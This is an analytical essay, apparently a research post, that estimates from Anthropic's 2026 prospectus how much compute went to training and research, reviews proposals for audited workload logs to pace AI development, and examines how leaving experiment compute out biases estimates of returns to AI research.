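Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contains the first published accounts of a standalone American frontier lab. The company filed it on 26 October to list its shares in New York, added third-quarter results on 2 November and priced the shares on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). Contracts and chip counts had already shown roughly how much compute Anthropic could use. The accounts show what it spent on serving paying customers, which analysts had previously taken from leaks. At least 66% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic did not report how it divided that spending between final training runs and experiments.

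### Where Anthropic books its compute

Anthropic reports one total for compute and infrastructure but divides the cost among three expense lines, which Tom's Hardware describes. Cost of revenue is what Anthropic pays to run Claude for paying customers. Research and development includes the compute for training and for research into new models, as well as any use of Claude by Anthropic itself. Sales and marketing consists largely of the fees that cloud platforms and other partners take for reselling Claude, but it also includes some compute, probably for free access to Claude, which earns no revenue and doesn't produce new models.

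The research line covers slightly more than development compute because it includes Anthropic's own use of Claude. Some of that use is part of development, such as writing code for a training experiment, but Anthropic may also book unrelated uses there, such as drafting a contract for the legal department.

Anthropic's own use of Claude may be growing quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the November amendment adds a warning that the company may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If Claude does more of the research, experiments could become a smaller share of the research line as running Claude takes up more of it, even while spending on both rises.

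### How the 66% is calculated

To find the minimum that went to development, Tom's Hardware subtracted everything that could have served users from the total:

| $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | Anthropic |
| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | 1.02 | 2.38 | Anthropic |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 | Tom's Hardware |
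| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 | Tom's Hardware |
| Minimum share of compute | 51% | 66% | Calculated from the rows above |

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* gives the same totals for compute and infrastructure.

The result is a minimum because the calculation treats all of cost of revenue as compute, although that line may include other costs, and uses the highest estimate for free access. If free access had used no compute, the remainder for 2026 would be $6.57 billion, or 73%, so the estimate for free access changes the share by at most seven percentage points.

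How Anthropic divides its costs could matter more, because the company doesn't disclose how it allocates the cost of its shared pool of chips among training, research and serving. Some chips might process customers' requests at busy times and run experiments at night, and the company would have to decide how much of their cost to assign to each use. If it assigned $1 billion to research that another company would have assigned to serving, the minimum would be 55% under the other company's method.

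The minimum share rose because the cost of serving paying customers grew only 2.3-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while compute for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold. Revenue rose 14-fold over the same period. Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", so the serving share partly reflects how much compute the company chose to give its customers. With more chips, it might have served more of them.

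The accounts also give a rough idea of compute's share of the research budget, which economists need for their growth models. OnlyCFO's newsletter article *Anthropic’s S-1* calculates that if half of research and development counted as a cost of revenue, 55.5% of revenue would have been left after those costs in the first half of 2026. The actual figure was about 85.4%. Half of research and development was therefore 29.9% of the $16.29 billion in revenue, so the full amount was about $9.7 billion. Compute made up at least 61% of that, based on Tom's Hardware's minimum figure. The corresponding share at MiniMax in 2024 was 74%.

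### Final runs and experiments in the same line

These figures don't separate final runs from other development compute. As an illustration only, suppose final runs took 10% to 25% of Anthropic's $5.93 billion in development compute, a range that covers the central estimates for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. Final runs would then have cost $0.6 billion to $1.5 billion in the half-year, leaving about $4.4 billion to $5.3 billion for other development compute, or 50% to 60% of Anthropic's total compute spending.

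The other companies' shares may not apply to Anthropic, however. OnlyCFO quotes Anthropic's statement that models released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. A company that replaces its models this quickly may do several final runs a year, and several released models can use the same experiments, as they did in the Allen Institute's earlier OLMo series. Both would raise the final-run share.

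Even if the range is right, experiments would account for only part of the $4.4 billion to $5.3 billion. If Anthropic spent $1 billion of it on its own use of Claude, for example, $3.4 billion to $4.3 billion would be left for experiments, synthetic data, failed runs and unreleased models.

### Testing the leaked figures

Before the filing, Epoch AI had estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending from reports in The Information, which gave revenue of $4.5 billion, training costs of $4.1 billion and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) of 40%. Epoch AI treated the training costs as development compute. It worked out inference from the margin, since 60% of $4.5 billion is $2.7 billion. The two add up to $6.8 billion of compute. The prospectus makes it possible to check some of these figures:

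| 2025, $ billion | From the leaks | From the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.5 | 4.59 |
| Compute | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| Total expenses | 9.7 | At least 10.7 |

The filed revenue comes from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. The $7.3 billion figure comes from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which relays The Wall Street Journal's account of a confidential draft. The leaked figures were about 2% too low for revenue and 7% too low for compute.

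The $0.5 billion difference in compute may come from what each total includes rather than from an error in the leaks. Epoch AI added training to the cost of serving paying customers, which would leave out free access if Anthropic books that under sales and marketing. Free access cost at most $0.12 billion in the first half of 2025 and $0.64 billion in the first half of 2026. If it cost about $0.4 billion in the second half of 2025, it would explain the whole difference. The prospectus total also covers "infrastructure", which might include items that the leaked figures did not.

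The leaked figures were less accurate for total expenses. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $2.545 billion and an operating loss of $5.224 billion in the first nine months of 2025, so its expenses were about $7.8 billion. It spent about $2.9 billion on compute in the last quarter, which brings the total to $10.7 billion before any salaries for those three months. Differences in definition could explain part of the gap, because Epoch AI started from a projected loss that left out depreciation. Epoch AI had calculated Anthropic's staff and other costs by subtracting compute from total expenses, so most of the error fell in that figure.

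The leaked figure for training is harder to check without the full-year split. If Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on development compute in 2025, including $1.20 billion by the end of June, it spent $2.9 billion in the second half. That would be 58% of its compute spending for those six months, between the minimums of 51% for the first half of 2025 and 66% for the first half of 2026. The leaked figure is therefore plausible, but so is any total from about $3.7 billion to $4.5 billion, because it would also put the second-half share between those two percentages.

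These leaked figures were also easier to get right than those in OpenAI's 2024 investor documents, because they dated from December, when the year was nearly over. Anthropic's accounts give more reason to trust a leaked year-end total, but little evidence about whether analysts correctly interpreted OpenAI's separate lines for training and research.

### How fast compute spending is growing

Anthropic's compute spending has grown faster in 2026 than it did in 2025. Press accounts of the filing contain enough figures to calculate its quarterly spending. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue that quarter was $11.555 billion, so compute cost about $5.6 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* says compute costs that quarter were 300% higher than a year earlier, which gives $1.4 billion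 for the second quarter of 2025. Subtracting these amounts from the half-year totals gives first-quarter spending for each year. For the third quarter of 2026, CNN Chile reports a nine-month total of $18.808 billion and year-on-year growth of 382%.

| Quarter | Compute and infrastructure, $ billion | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 0.9 | |
| April–June 2025 | 1.4 | |
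| July–September 2025 | 2.0 | |
| October–December 2025 | 2.9 | |
| January–March 2026 | 3.4 | 3.6 times |
| April–June 2026 | 5.6 | 4.0 times |
| July–September 2026 | 9.9 | 4.8 times |

The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is the least certain, because it depends on the $7.3 billion from the draft prospectus. The other figures are consistent with the 329% growth that Mint reports for the first nine months of 2026.

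Anthropic's compute spending grew about 2.9-fold in 2025, if press reports of $2.5 billion for 2024 are right. If it spends as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, its 2026 total will be $28.7 billion, 3.9 times the 2025 total. OpenAI's spending grew about 2.4-fold in 2025, judging by Epoch AI's breakdown for 2024 and the reported cloud bill for 2025, and would roughly triple in 2026 on Brockman's forecast. Anthropic's spending has therefore been growing faster, from a smaller base, though this comparison relies on company accounts for Anthropic and on leaks and a forecast for OpenAI.

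Anthropic's compute spending has recently grown faster than the amount of compute it buys. The company told investors that $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute, about half of the quarter's bill, was under short-term commitments. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. If it cost twice as much, the quarter's compute would have cost $7.4 billion at the long-term price. If Anthropic also used no short-term compute in the second quarter, the amount it bought rose by 32%, while its spending rose by 77%.

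The expensive compute could also have changed how spending is split between serving customers and development. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds the capacity it has already arranged. If the company charged most of the $5.0 billion to serving customers, development's share of spending may have fallen below 66% in the third quarter even if researchers kept all their chips.

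The quarterly figures can also be used to check Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A fleet of that size, running throughout the first quarter of 2026, would have provided about 2.6 billion chip-hours. Anthropic spent $3.4 billion in that quarter, or about $1.32 per chip-hour, well below the $1.95 that Epoch AI assumed for the end of 2024. At $1.95, $3.4 billion would have paid for about 800,000 H100-equivalents, slightly below the lower end of Epoch AI's interval.

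Chips added late in 2025 cannot explain the low first-quarter figure, because Anthropic records the expense as compute becomes available, so the figure would already include their cost. Anthropic either paid much less per chip than Epoch AI had assumed, perhaps because so many were Amazon's Trainium2, or had fewer chips than Epoch AI had assumed.

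## Since September 2026: counting workloads instead of dollars

A company's accounts record what it paid for compute, while a workload log records which jobs its chips ran and for how long. If Anthropic pays twice as much for short-term compute as for the same chips under a long contract, an experiment on the short-term chips costs twice as much but uses the same number of chip-hours. A log also lists each job separately, so it doesn't require an accounting rule to divide the cost of a shared pool.

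Logs can also be incomplete. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered*, a page of statistics about one of its computing clusters, reports 810,100 chip-hours for the year to date and estimates that renting them would have cost $2.7 million. The university can't price the hours exactly because the cluster's software records that a job used a chip but not which model. The total also counts all the time that jobs reserved, including time when a chip was idle.

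### Anthropic's count for one week in July

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on 17 September 2026, more than a month before it filed its prospectus. The paper reports how much of the company's AI research AI systems do, how well the company oversees those systems, and how it allocates compute. The compute measurement covers the week of 13 to 20 July, when about 6% of development compute went to safety work. Development compute excludes compute for serving customers. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment (getting models to behave as intended), interpretability (studying how they work internally) and evaluations as examples of safety work.

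When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted its compute as capability work, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The 6% figure for safety is therefore a low estimate. Anthropic also warned that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety because some safety research depends more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

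Neither the 6% nor a second figure from the count, 12%, separates experiments from final training runs. Safety work can involve either. Testing a new way to train a model to refuse dangerous requests is an experiment, but the same training may later become part of a final run.

News reports differ on what the 12% means. Soni, Business Today, Infobae and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describe it as the safety share of the compute used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), published more than five weeks after Anthropic released the figures, instead describes it as AI-driven research's share of all development compute. The first reading is probably correct. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg report, Ghaffary writes that 6% to 12% of computing resources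 went to safety monitoring, "depending on the type of research being done", which makes sense only if both numbers are safety shares.

The disagreement affects estimates of how much compute AI-driven research uses. On EconoTimes' reading, it uses 12% of development compute. On the more likely reading, the two figures only show that it used at most about half. If it had used more than half, and 12% of that had gone to safety, the overall safety share would have been above 6% from AI-driven research alone. If it used a quarter, for example, then 4% of the compute for the rest of Anthropic's research went to safety.

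One week is also too short to show how a lab normally divides its compute. In the earlier example, the lab's final-run share was 12.5% for the year, but a count of any single week would give either 50% or zero. The safety share could change too if a final run displaced safety research. Mint reports that Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, which would help.

### What Dean and Larsen want companies to log

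Two months after Anthropic's count, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a standard method for such counts, with an outside auditor to check them. They want companies to slow the development of more capable AI ("pacing") by moving compute from capabilities research to other uses. That would require a trustworthy record of where the compute goes.

Under their proposal, a company would log every job it runs. Each entry would contain the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time window, plus details that depend on the kind of work:

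| Workload | Other details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job, any jobs or agents it started |
| Serving customers | Customer's access key, model, number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Access key, model, number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training, any research jobs launched |
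| Monitoring | Owner, model, number of tokens, the workloads it monitors |

For the last three kinds of work, the log would also keep transcripts, except where the company has promised not to retain the data.

The company would then convert the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Dean and Larsen's sample log begins with a research job that took 96,000 hours on GB200 chips. Epoch AI's ratio of 2.53 H100s to one GB200 would convert that to about 243,000 H100-equivalent hours. A different ratio would change the total, so Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use.

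Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers would label each job as capabilities work or other work. The company would also estimate how much compute sat idle because of downtime, spare machines or new racks not yet in use. It would publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had labelled as non-capabilities work, with projects that used more compute more likely to be chosen.

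### The line between capabilities research and other work

Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Their main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to support any of these. This appears stricter than Anthropic's rule, though Soni describes that rule only for work that advances both goals equally. If a project was mostly about safety but made models slightly more capable, Anthropic might count it as safety work, while Dean and Larsen would count it as capabilities research. Their definition could therefore give a lower safety share for the same week of work.

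They acknowledge that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer a more detailed definition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be simple and hard to evade, but would also discourage companies from doing safety research and releasing models to outside users. They therefore exclude some safety research and product development. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They care little about how companies classify activities that use hardly any compute.

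Dean and Larsen's blog post, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrates the method with two invented disclosures, one from a company that is not pacing and one from a company that is:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
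| Other serving of customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the headline figures of 66% and 20% for capabilities research. The 1% makes both the headline figure and the column add up, but the example doesn't include it. Customers' exchanges count as capabilities work if the company uses them to train a model.

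In the example without pacing, other research takes about 6% of all research compute, the same share as safety work in Anthropic's count. The 66% also happens to match the minimum share of compute spending that went to development in Anthropic's accounts, but Anthropic's figure included safety research and Dean and Larsen's doesn't.

### How accurate an audited count could be

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a limit would have a strong incentive to misreport its work. They claim that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. This estimate is based on argument rather than a trial audit, and it assumes that the measures are in place and effective and that the labels are honest. They write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

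If the 6% means six percentage points of the company's total compute, a reported 20% for capabilities research could really be anywhere from 14% to 26%. That might be too imprecise to enforce a strict limit, but it would be a large improvement on current estimates. The outsider's estimate in the earlier example had a margin of error of about 25 units out of 100.

### A label for final runs and experiments

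Dean and Larsen's categories would count both final runs and most experiments as capabilities research, so they would not measure experiment compute. If each job in the same log were also labeled as a final run or an experiment, an analyst could measure experiment compute directly by adding up the weighted chip-hours of the experiments, without estimating cloud prices or the training FLOP of released models. Jobs such as generating synthetic data or writing code for staff would fall into neither group. Safety experiments would need the label too, since they also use compute to learn something.

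The label would be hard to apply because a company may not know whether a run is final until it decides to release the model. It could mark the run as a candidate and correct the entry later, but the research entries in Dean and Larsen's log have no field for the model that a job produces. Adding that field would let an auditor trace a released model back to the jobs that made it.

In reinforcement learning, Dean and Larsen classify a model's attempts at training tasks as internal use of models, while the training itself may be a separate research job. Unless both entries had the same label, the log would undercount final runs that used a lot of reinforcement learning.

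Even a well-labelled log would give shares of chip-hours, not of FLOP, unless it also recorded the utilisation of each job.

The distinction between final runs and experiments also matters for policy. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that delaying training runs without slowing software progress would let companies accumulate better methods they had not yet used. Capabilities could then jump when a regulator allowed the next large run. A regulator who looked only at final runs would miss this build-up, but could see some of the work behind it in a log of experiments.

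### Whether companies should publish the counts

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic, for example, chose which week of July to report and how to classify the work. Business Today reports that Anthropic wants other labs to publish comparable figures but acknowledges that no standard method exists.

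Economists could use such figures even if no government wanted to slow AI down. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* had already urged researchers to report the compute behind their results, so that others could tell how much progress came from scale and how much from better algorithms. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking several other quantities, including capital's share of spending on AI research. That share also depends on salaries, so workload logs would have to be used alongside financial accounts.

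The main argument against publication is that it could help competitors. Anthropic's handling of an outside review shows how much a company may want to withhold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, drew on internal data and staff interviews for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the redactions. He says the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, though he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

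OpenAI accepted a similar drawback when it released figures on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who acknowledged that the data would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

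The same post quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who considers perplexity a better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. That is a good reason not to measure progress by compute. But estimating the returns to research requires knowing the inputs, including experiment compute, as well as the results.

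The trade-secret argument is weaker for broad totals than for research details. Publishing the percentage of compute spent on experiments once a year would reveal little about what a company had tested. Publishing it every two weeks could show competitors when a large final run had started, but a company could avoid much of that problem by delaying publication or showing recent figures only to an auditor. Lifland considers public disclosure ideal but less necessary than outside verification.

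Dean and Larsen want to rely on voluntary reports only briefly. They suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53, a California law, requires of large AI developers. They want the disclosures to move as soon as possible into financial filings or come under direct regulation, where misreporting would carry real penalties. The prospectuses that MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public support this approach, since all three contain detailed spending figures.

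A legal duty would also have drawbacks. Regulators would have to decide what counts as capabilities research, a boundary that even its proponents consider fuzzy, and companies could then relabel work to suit it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues support greater transparency about automated AI research but are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. They want any measures to impose little burden, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely, and to avoid creating a regulatory body that others could misuse. An audited annual split between final runs, experiments and other development work would be enough to measure experiment compute, and it would fit those conditions better than a fortnightly count of every workload.

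## Why estimates of research returns leave experiment compute out

Most published estimates of the returns to AI research, meaning how much software improves when developers put more into research, measure that input by counting people or papers. If experiment compute grew over the same years, these estimates attribute to researchers some of the progress that came from extra chips. Lasting acceleration is then less likely than the estimates imply if AI systems take over the research.

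### The research production equation

The usual starting point is a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied it to software with a single research input. With two inputs, labour and experiment compute, it becomes:

growth rate of A = θ × (L^a × E^(1−a))^k × A^(−b)

A is software efficiency, which doubles when a given capability takes half as much compute. L is research labour, E is experiment compute, and a is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1. The exponent k measures how much progress speeds up when both inputs grow. It is below 1 if people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and θ sets the overall pace. The returns parameter r is k divided by b.

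If progress has been steady, economists can calculate r from growth rates alone. For A to grow at a constant rate, growth in research input must exactly offset the rising difficulty of finding improvements. That means k times the growth of the combined input equals b times the growth of A, which gives:

growth of A = r × [a × growth of L + (1 − a) × growth of E]

The growth rates are natural logarithms of yearly multiples, so a tripling counts as 1.099 and a 40% rise as 0.336.

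If AI systems do all the research and the lab gets no new chips, L becomes the number of AI researchers that the existing chips can run. L rises in proportion to A, provided that better software reduces the compute needed to run models as well as to train them. E stays the same. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(ak − b), so progress accelerates only if ak > b, which is equivalent to ar > 1. Whitfill and Wu derive the same condition in different notation. If experiments needed no compute, a would be 1 and the condition would be r > 1, the threshold that most of the literature uses.

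The equation is fairly favourable to acceleration, because it assumes extra labour can make up for missing experiment compute without limit. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the equation assumes, fixed experiment compute eventually stops the acceleration. Whitfill and Wu find only one exception, in which each discovery makes the next so much easier that even a human team of constant size would produce accelerating progress.

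### Estimates that count people

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, who worked at Epoch AI, estimated r for five kinds of software. For four of the five, they measured research input by counting the people who wrote relevant papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications.

| Software | Progress in efficiency | Research input | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
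| Reinforcement learning | Doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which test whether logical conditions can all hold | Doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, a type of optimisation | Doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Stockfish, a chess engine | Grew 55% a year, 2013–2024 | Tests per day | 0.83 | Standard error of 0.15 |

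The ranges for the first four estimates are 90% intervals. Each of these estimates is based on a single data point, the average rate of progress over the whole period.

Erdil and colleagues warn that counting researchers could miss the contribution of growing experiment compute. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, explains that the simple version of the model assumes progress comes only from thinking, so the model overstates the case for runaway progress if experiments also matter and better software does little to reduce the compute they need.

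The chess estimate is the exception, because its input, tests per day, is a count of experiments. It leaves out the developers' labour instead. It is also the only estimate below 1, but the choice of input doesn't explain that, since dividing the 55% growth in efficiency by the 23% growth in tests gives 2.4. Erdil and colleagues got 0.83 by fitting a statistical model to detailed records of tests and engine versions, which they did not have for the other fields.

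Later forecasts reused these figures. Davidson and Houlden write in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) that they drew heavily on Epoch AI's 2024 estimates, and their central value for r is 1.2. Eth and Davidson also drew heavily on those estimates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, and their range for r is 1 to 4. The agreement between all these works is weak evidence because they share much of the same data.

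In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill extended the method to language models by counting papers. Their central estimate of r was 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. They treat the number of papers as a rough measure of labour and compute combined, since a paper usually takes both. Even if that is right, the number to compare with 1 is a × r rather than r. With equal weights on labour and compute, a × r is about 0.95.

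Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, deliberately leaves out experiment compute and covers only whether AI thinking can replace human thinking in research. Tadepalli considers experiment compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, but writes that it "appears nowhere in the model". He measures research input by staff growth at frontier labs, about 2.4-fold a year, and estimates that software efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff gives returns of 1.07, just above the threshold.

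Tadepalli also calculates which measurements would most reduce uncertainty about whether acceleration is likely. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of that uncertainty, and knowing the growth of research input would remove 11%. The 11% covers only uncertainty about staff growth. Because the model leaves out experiment compute, it can't show how useful measuring that compute would be.

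### Why the compute figures are missing

Researchers can count people over long periods. The author counts for SAT solvers and linear programming cover two decades, and estimates of the number of researchers in the United States go back to 1948. By contrast, Epoch AI's estimates of how OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai divided their development compute cover only one year for each company. Calculating a growth rate requires at least two comparable years. Anthropic's accounts cover more than one year, but they combine experiments with final runs.

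Cunningham and colleagues list other gaps in the data. Staff counts for AI labs include people who do no research. Total research spending, adjusted for prices, could replace separate figures for labour and compute, but they found no series of spending over time. They also found no suitable price index, because the price of compute falls quickly while wages do not. Because they did not know the shares of spending on labour, experiments and AI researchers, they assumed that total research input triples each year.

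Data from the labs would still leave out universities. Ho and Whitfill point out that frontier labs build on academic research, and that nobody knows how much compute academics have used for research over time.

Even with good records of both inputs, economists might not be able to tell how much each one contributes, because statistical methods struggle to separate the effects of two quantities that rise together. Erdil and colleagues found this problem in data on the US economy, where research input and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of data were only about as useful as three for estimating k and b separately. Labour and experiment compute at AI labs have probably risen together too, so economists may have to infer each input's weight from budgets or from trials that give teams different amounts of compute.

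### How the omission biases the result

A labour-only estimate divides the growth of A by the growth of L. Replacing the growth of A with the right-hand side of the steady-growth equation shows what this calculation really measures:

labour-only estimate = a × r + (1 − a) × r × (growth of E / growth of L)

The first term, a × r, determines whether progress accelerates. The second is the bias, which is positive whenever experiment compute was growing, even if more slowly than labour.

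To see how large the bias can be, suppose that each year software efficiency triples, research labour grows 40% and experiment compute grows 3.5-fold. Labour and compute have equal weights, so a is 0.5. The 3.5-fold growth is an assumption, although Anthropic's total compute spending has grown at a similar rate.

- Labour alone: r = 1.099 / 0.336 ≈ 3.3
- Both inputs: r = 1.099 / (0.5 × 0.336 + 0.5 × 1.253) ≈ 1.4
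- With AI researchers and fixed compute: a × r ≈ 0.7

The labour-only estimate implies that doubling the number of researchers eventually makes software almost ten times as efficient, and that AI research accelerates easily. When the estimate also includes experiment compute, the same history implies that progress slows once the supply of chips stops growing.

The gap is especially large because the 40% growth in labour is slower than staff growth at frontier labs. But the bias does not depend on slow staff growth. With Tadepalli's figures for staff and efficiency, 3.5-fold growth in experiment compute, and equal weights, r is about 0.87 and a × r is about 0.44, compared with his 1.07.

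Faster software progress could reverse the result again. With those inputs, a × r exceeds 1 if efficiency grows more than about 8.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of tenfold growth for all software improvements combined, but the other estimates they list are much lower.

The growth of models also biases estimates of r. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that these estimates come from years when compute was growing rapidly, and that some software improvements only pay off at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives large gains when a developer trains with a lot of compute and small gains otherwise. Tadepalli cites a study that attributed a 2,700-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 to changes of this kind, and only a 2.6-fold gain to changes that work equally well at any scale.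 If these gains depended on larger training runs, research with a fixed supply of chips would produce less progress than the historical record suggests, even if the estimates counted every experiment.

### Final-run compute is a poor substitute

Outsiders know much more about final training runs than about experiments. They can use the growth in compute for final runs to estimate the growth in compute for experiments, but only if final runs stay a constant share of development compute.

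If the final-run share falls from 30% to 10% in two years, and all other development compute counts as experiments, the ratio of experiment compute to final-run compute rises from 2.33 (70/30) to 9 (90/10). Experiment compute's growth factor over the two years is therefore 3.9 times that of final-run compute, or about twice as large each year.

An error of that size would change the conclusion of the earlier example. If experiment compute grew 3.5-fold a year while the final-run share fell this quickly, final-run compute grew only about 1.8-fold. An analyst who used the growth of final runs would calculate an r of 2.4 and an a × r of 1.2, and wrongly conclude that progress accelerates. If the final-run share had risen instead, the analyst's estimate of r would be too low.

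No frontier lab has published enough data to show how its share has changed, but the gap in growth between the Allen Institute's two audits was larger than in this example.

Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute is always one third of training compute, so their figures for research compute grow exactly as fast as training compute. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate the growth of experiment compute from the growth in the total number of AI chips. This is accurate only if experiments use a constant share of all chips, including those that serve customers.

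### Cheaper experiments, smaller runs and other weights

Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a lab with a fixed number of chips could run more experiments each year. This doesn't by itself answer the bias argument, because software had the same effect in the past. In the main example, if compute per experiment fell as fast as software improved, the number of experiments grew 10.5-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, and the historical estimate of r falls to 0.82. Both inputs now rise with A when AI does the research, so progress accelerates only if r > 1, and it still slows down. The same is true for any other constant relationship between software efficiency and compute per experiment. A larger reduction in compute per experiment helps future research, but it also means that past progress took more experiments, and the two effects cancel out in the test for acceleration.

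The objection is stronger if the compute needed for each experiment falls faster than it did in the past. Final training runs have been growing, and researchers may have had to enlarge their experiments to learn anything useful about the next model. If the supply of chips stopped growing, final runs would stop growing too, and researchers could use all the compute saved by better software to run more experiments.

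In the extreme case, a useful experiment always takes a fixed fraction of the final run's compute. If experiment compute grew at the same rate as final-run compute, the number of useful experiments stayed constant, and the labour-only estimate gives the correct value of a × r. If the final-run share was falling as in the previous example, the number of useful experiments roughly doubled each year, and a × r is about 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues list the relationship between training compute and the need for experiments as an open question. The answer could determine whether the labour-only estimates are badly wrong or roughly right.

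AI systems doing research might also learn more from small runs than human researchers do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* mentions this possibility, along with research methods that rely less on compute, and better algorithms that need no experiments. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate, which is evidence against relying on small runs. Hugging Face had a similar experience with helpful changes. Human researchers already learn what they can from small runs, so AI systems would have to learn more from them than people have.

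Leaving out academic research could bias the estimates in the other direction. Ho and Whitfill think labour and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI labs, so including universities would lower the growth of research input and raise r. If including them reduced labour growth in the main example from 40% to 25%, and growth in experiment compute from 3.5-fold to 2.5-fold, a × r would rise from 0.7 to 0.96.

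The equal weights are also an assumption, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Weight on labour, a | r | a × r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (labour only) | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.75 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.33 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

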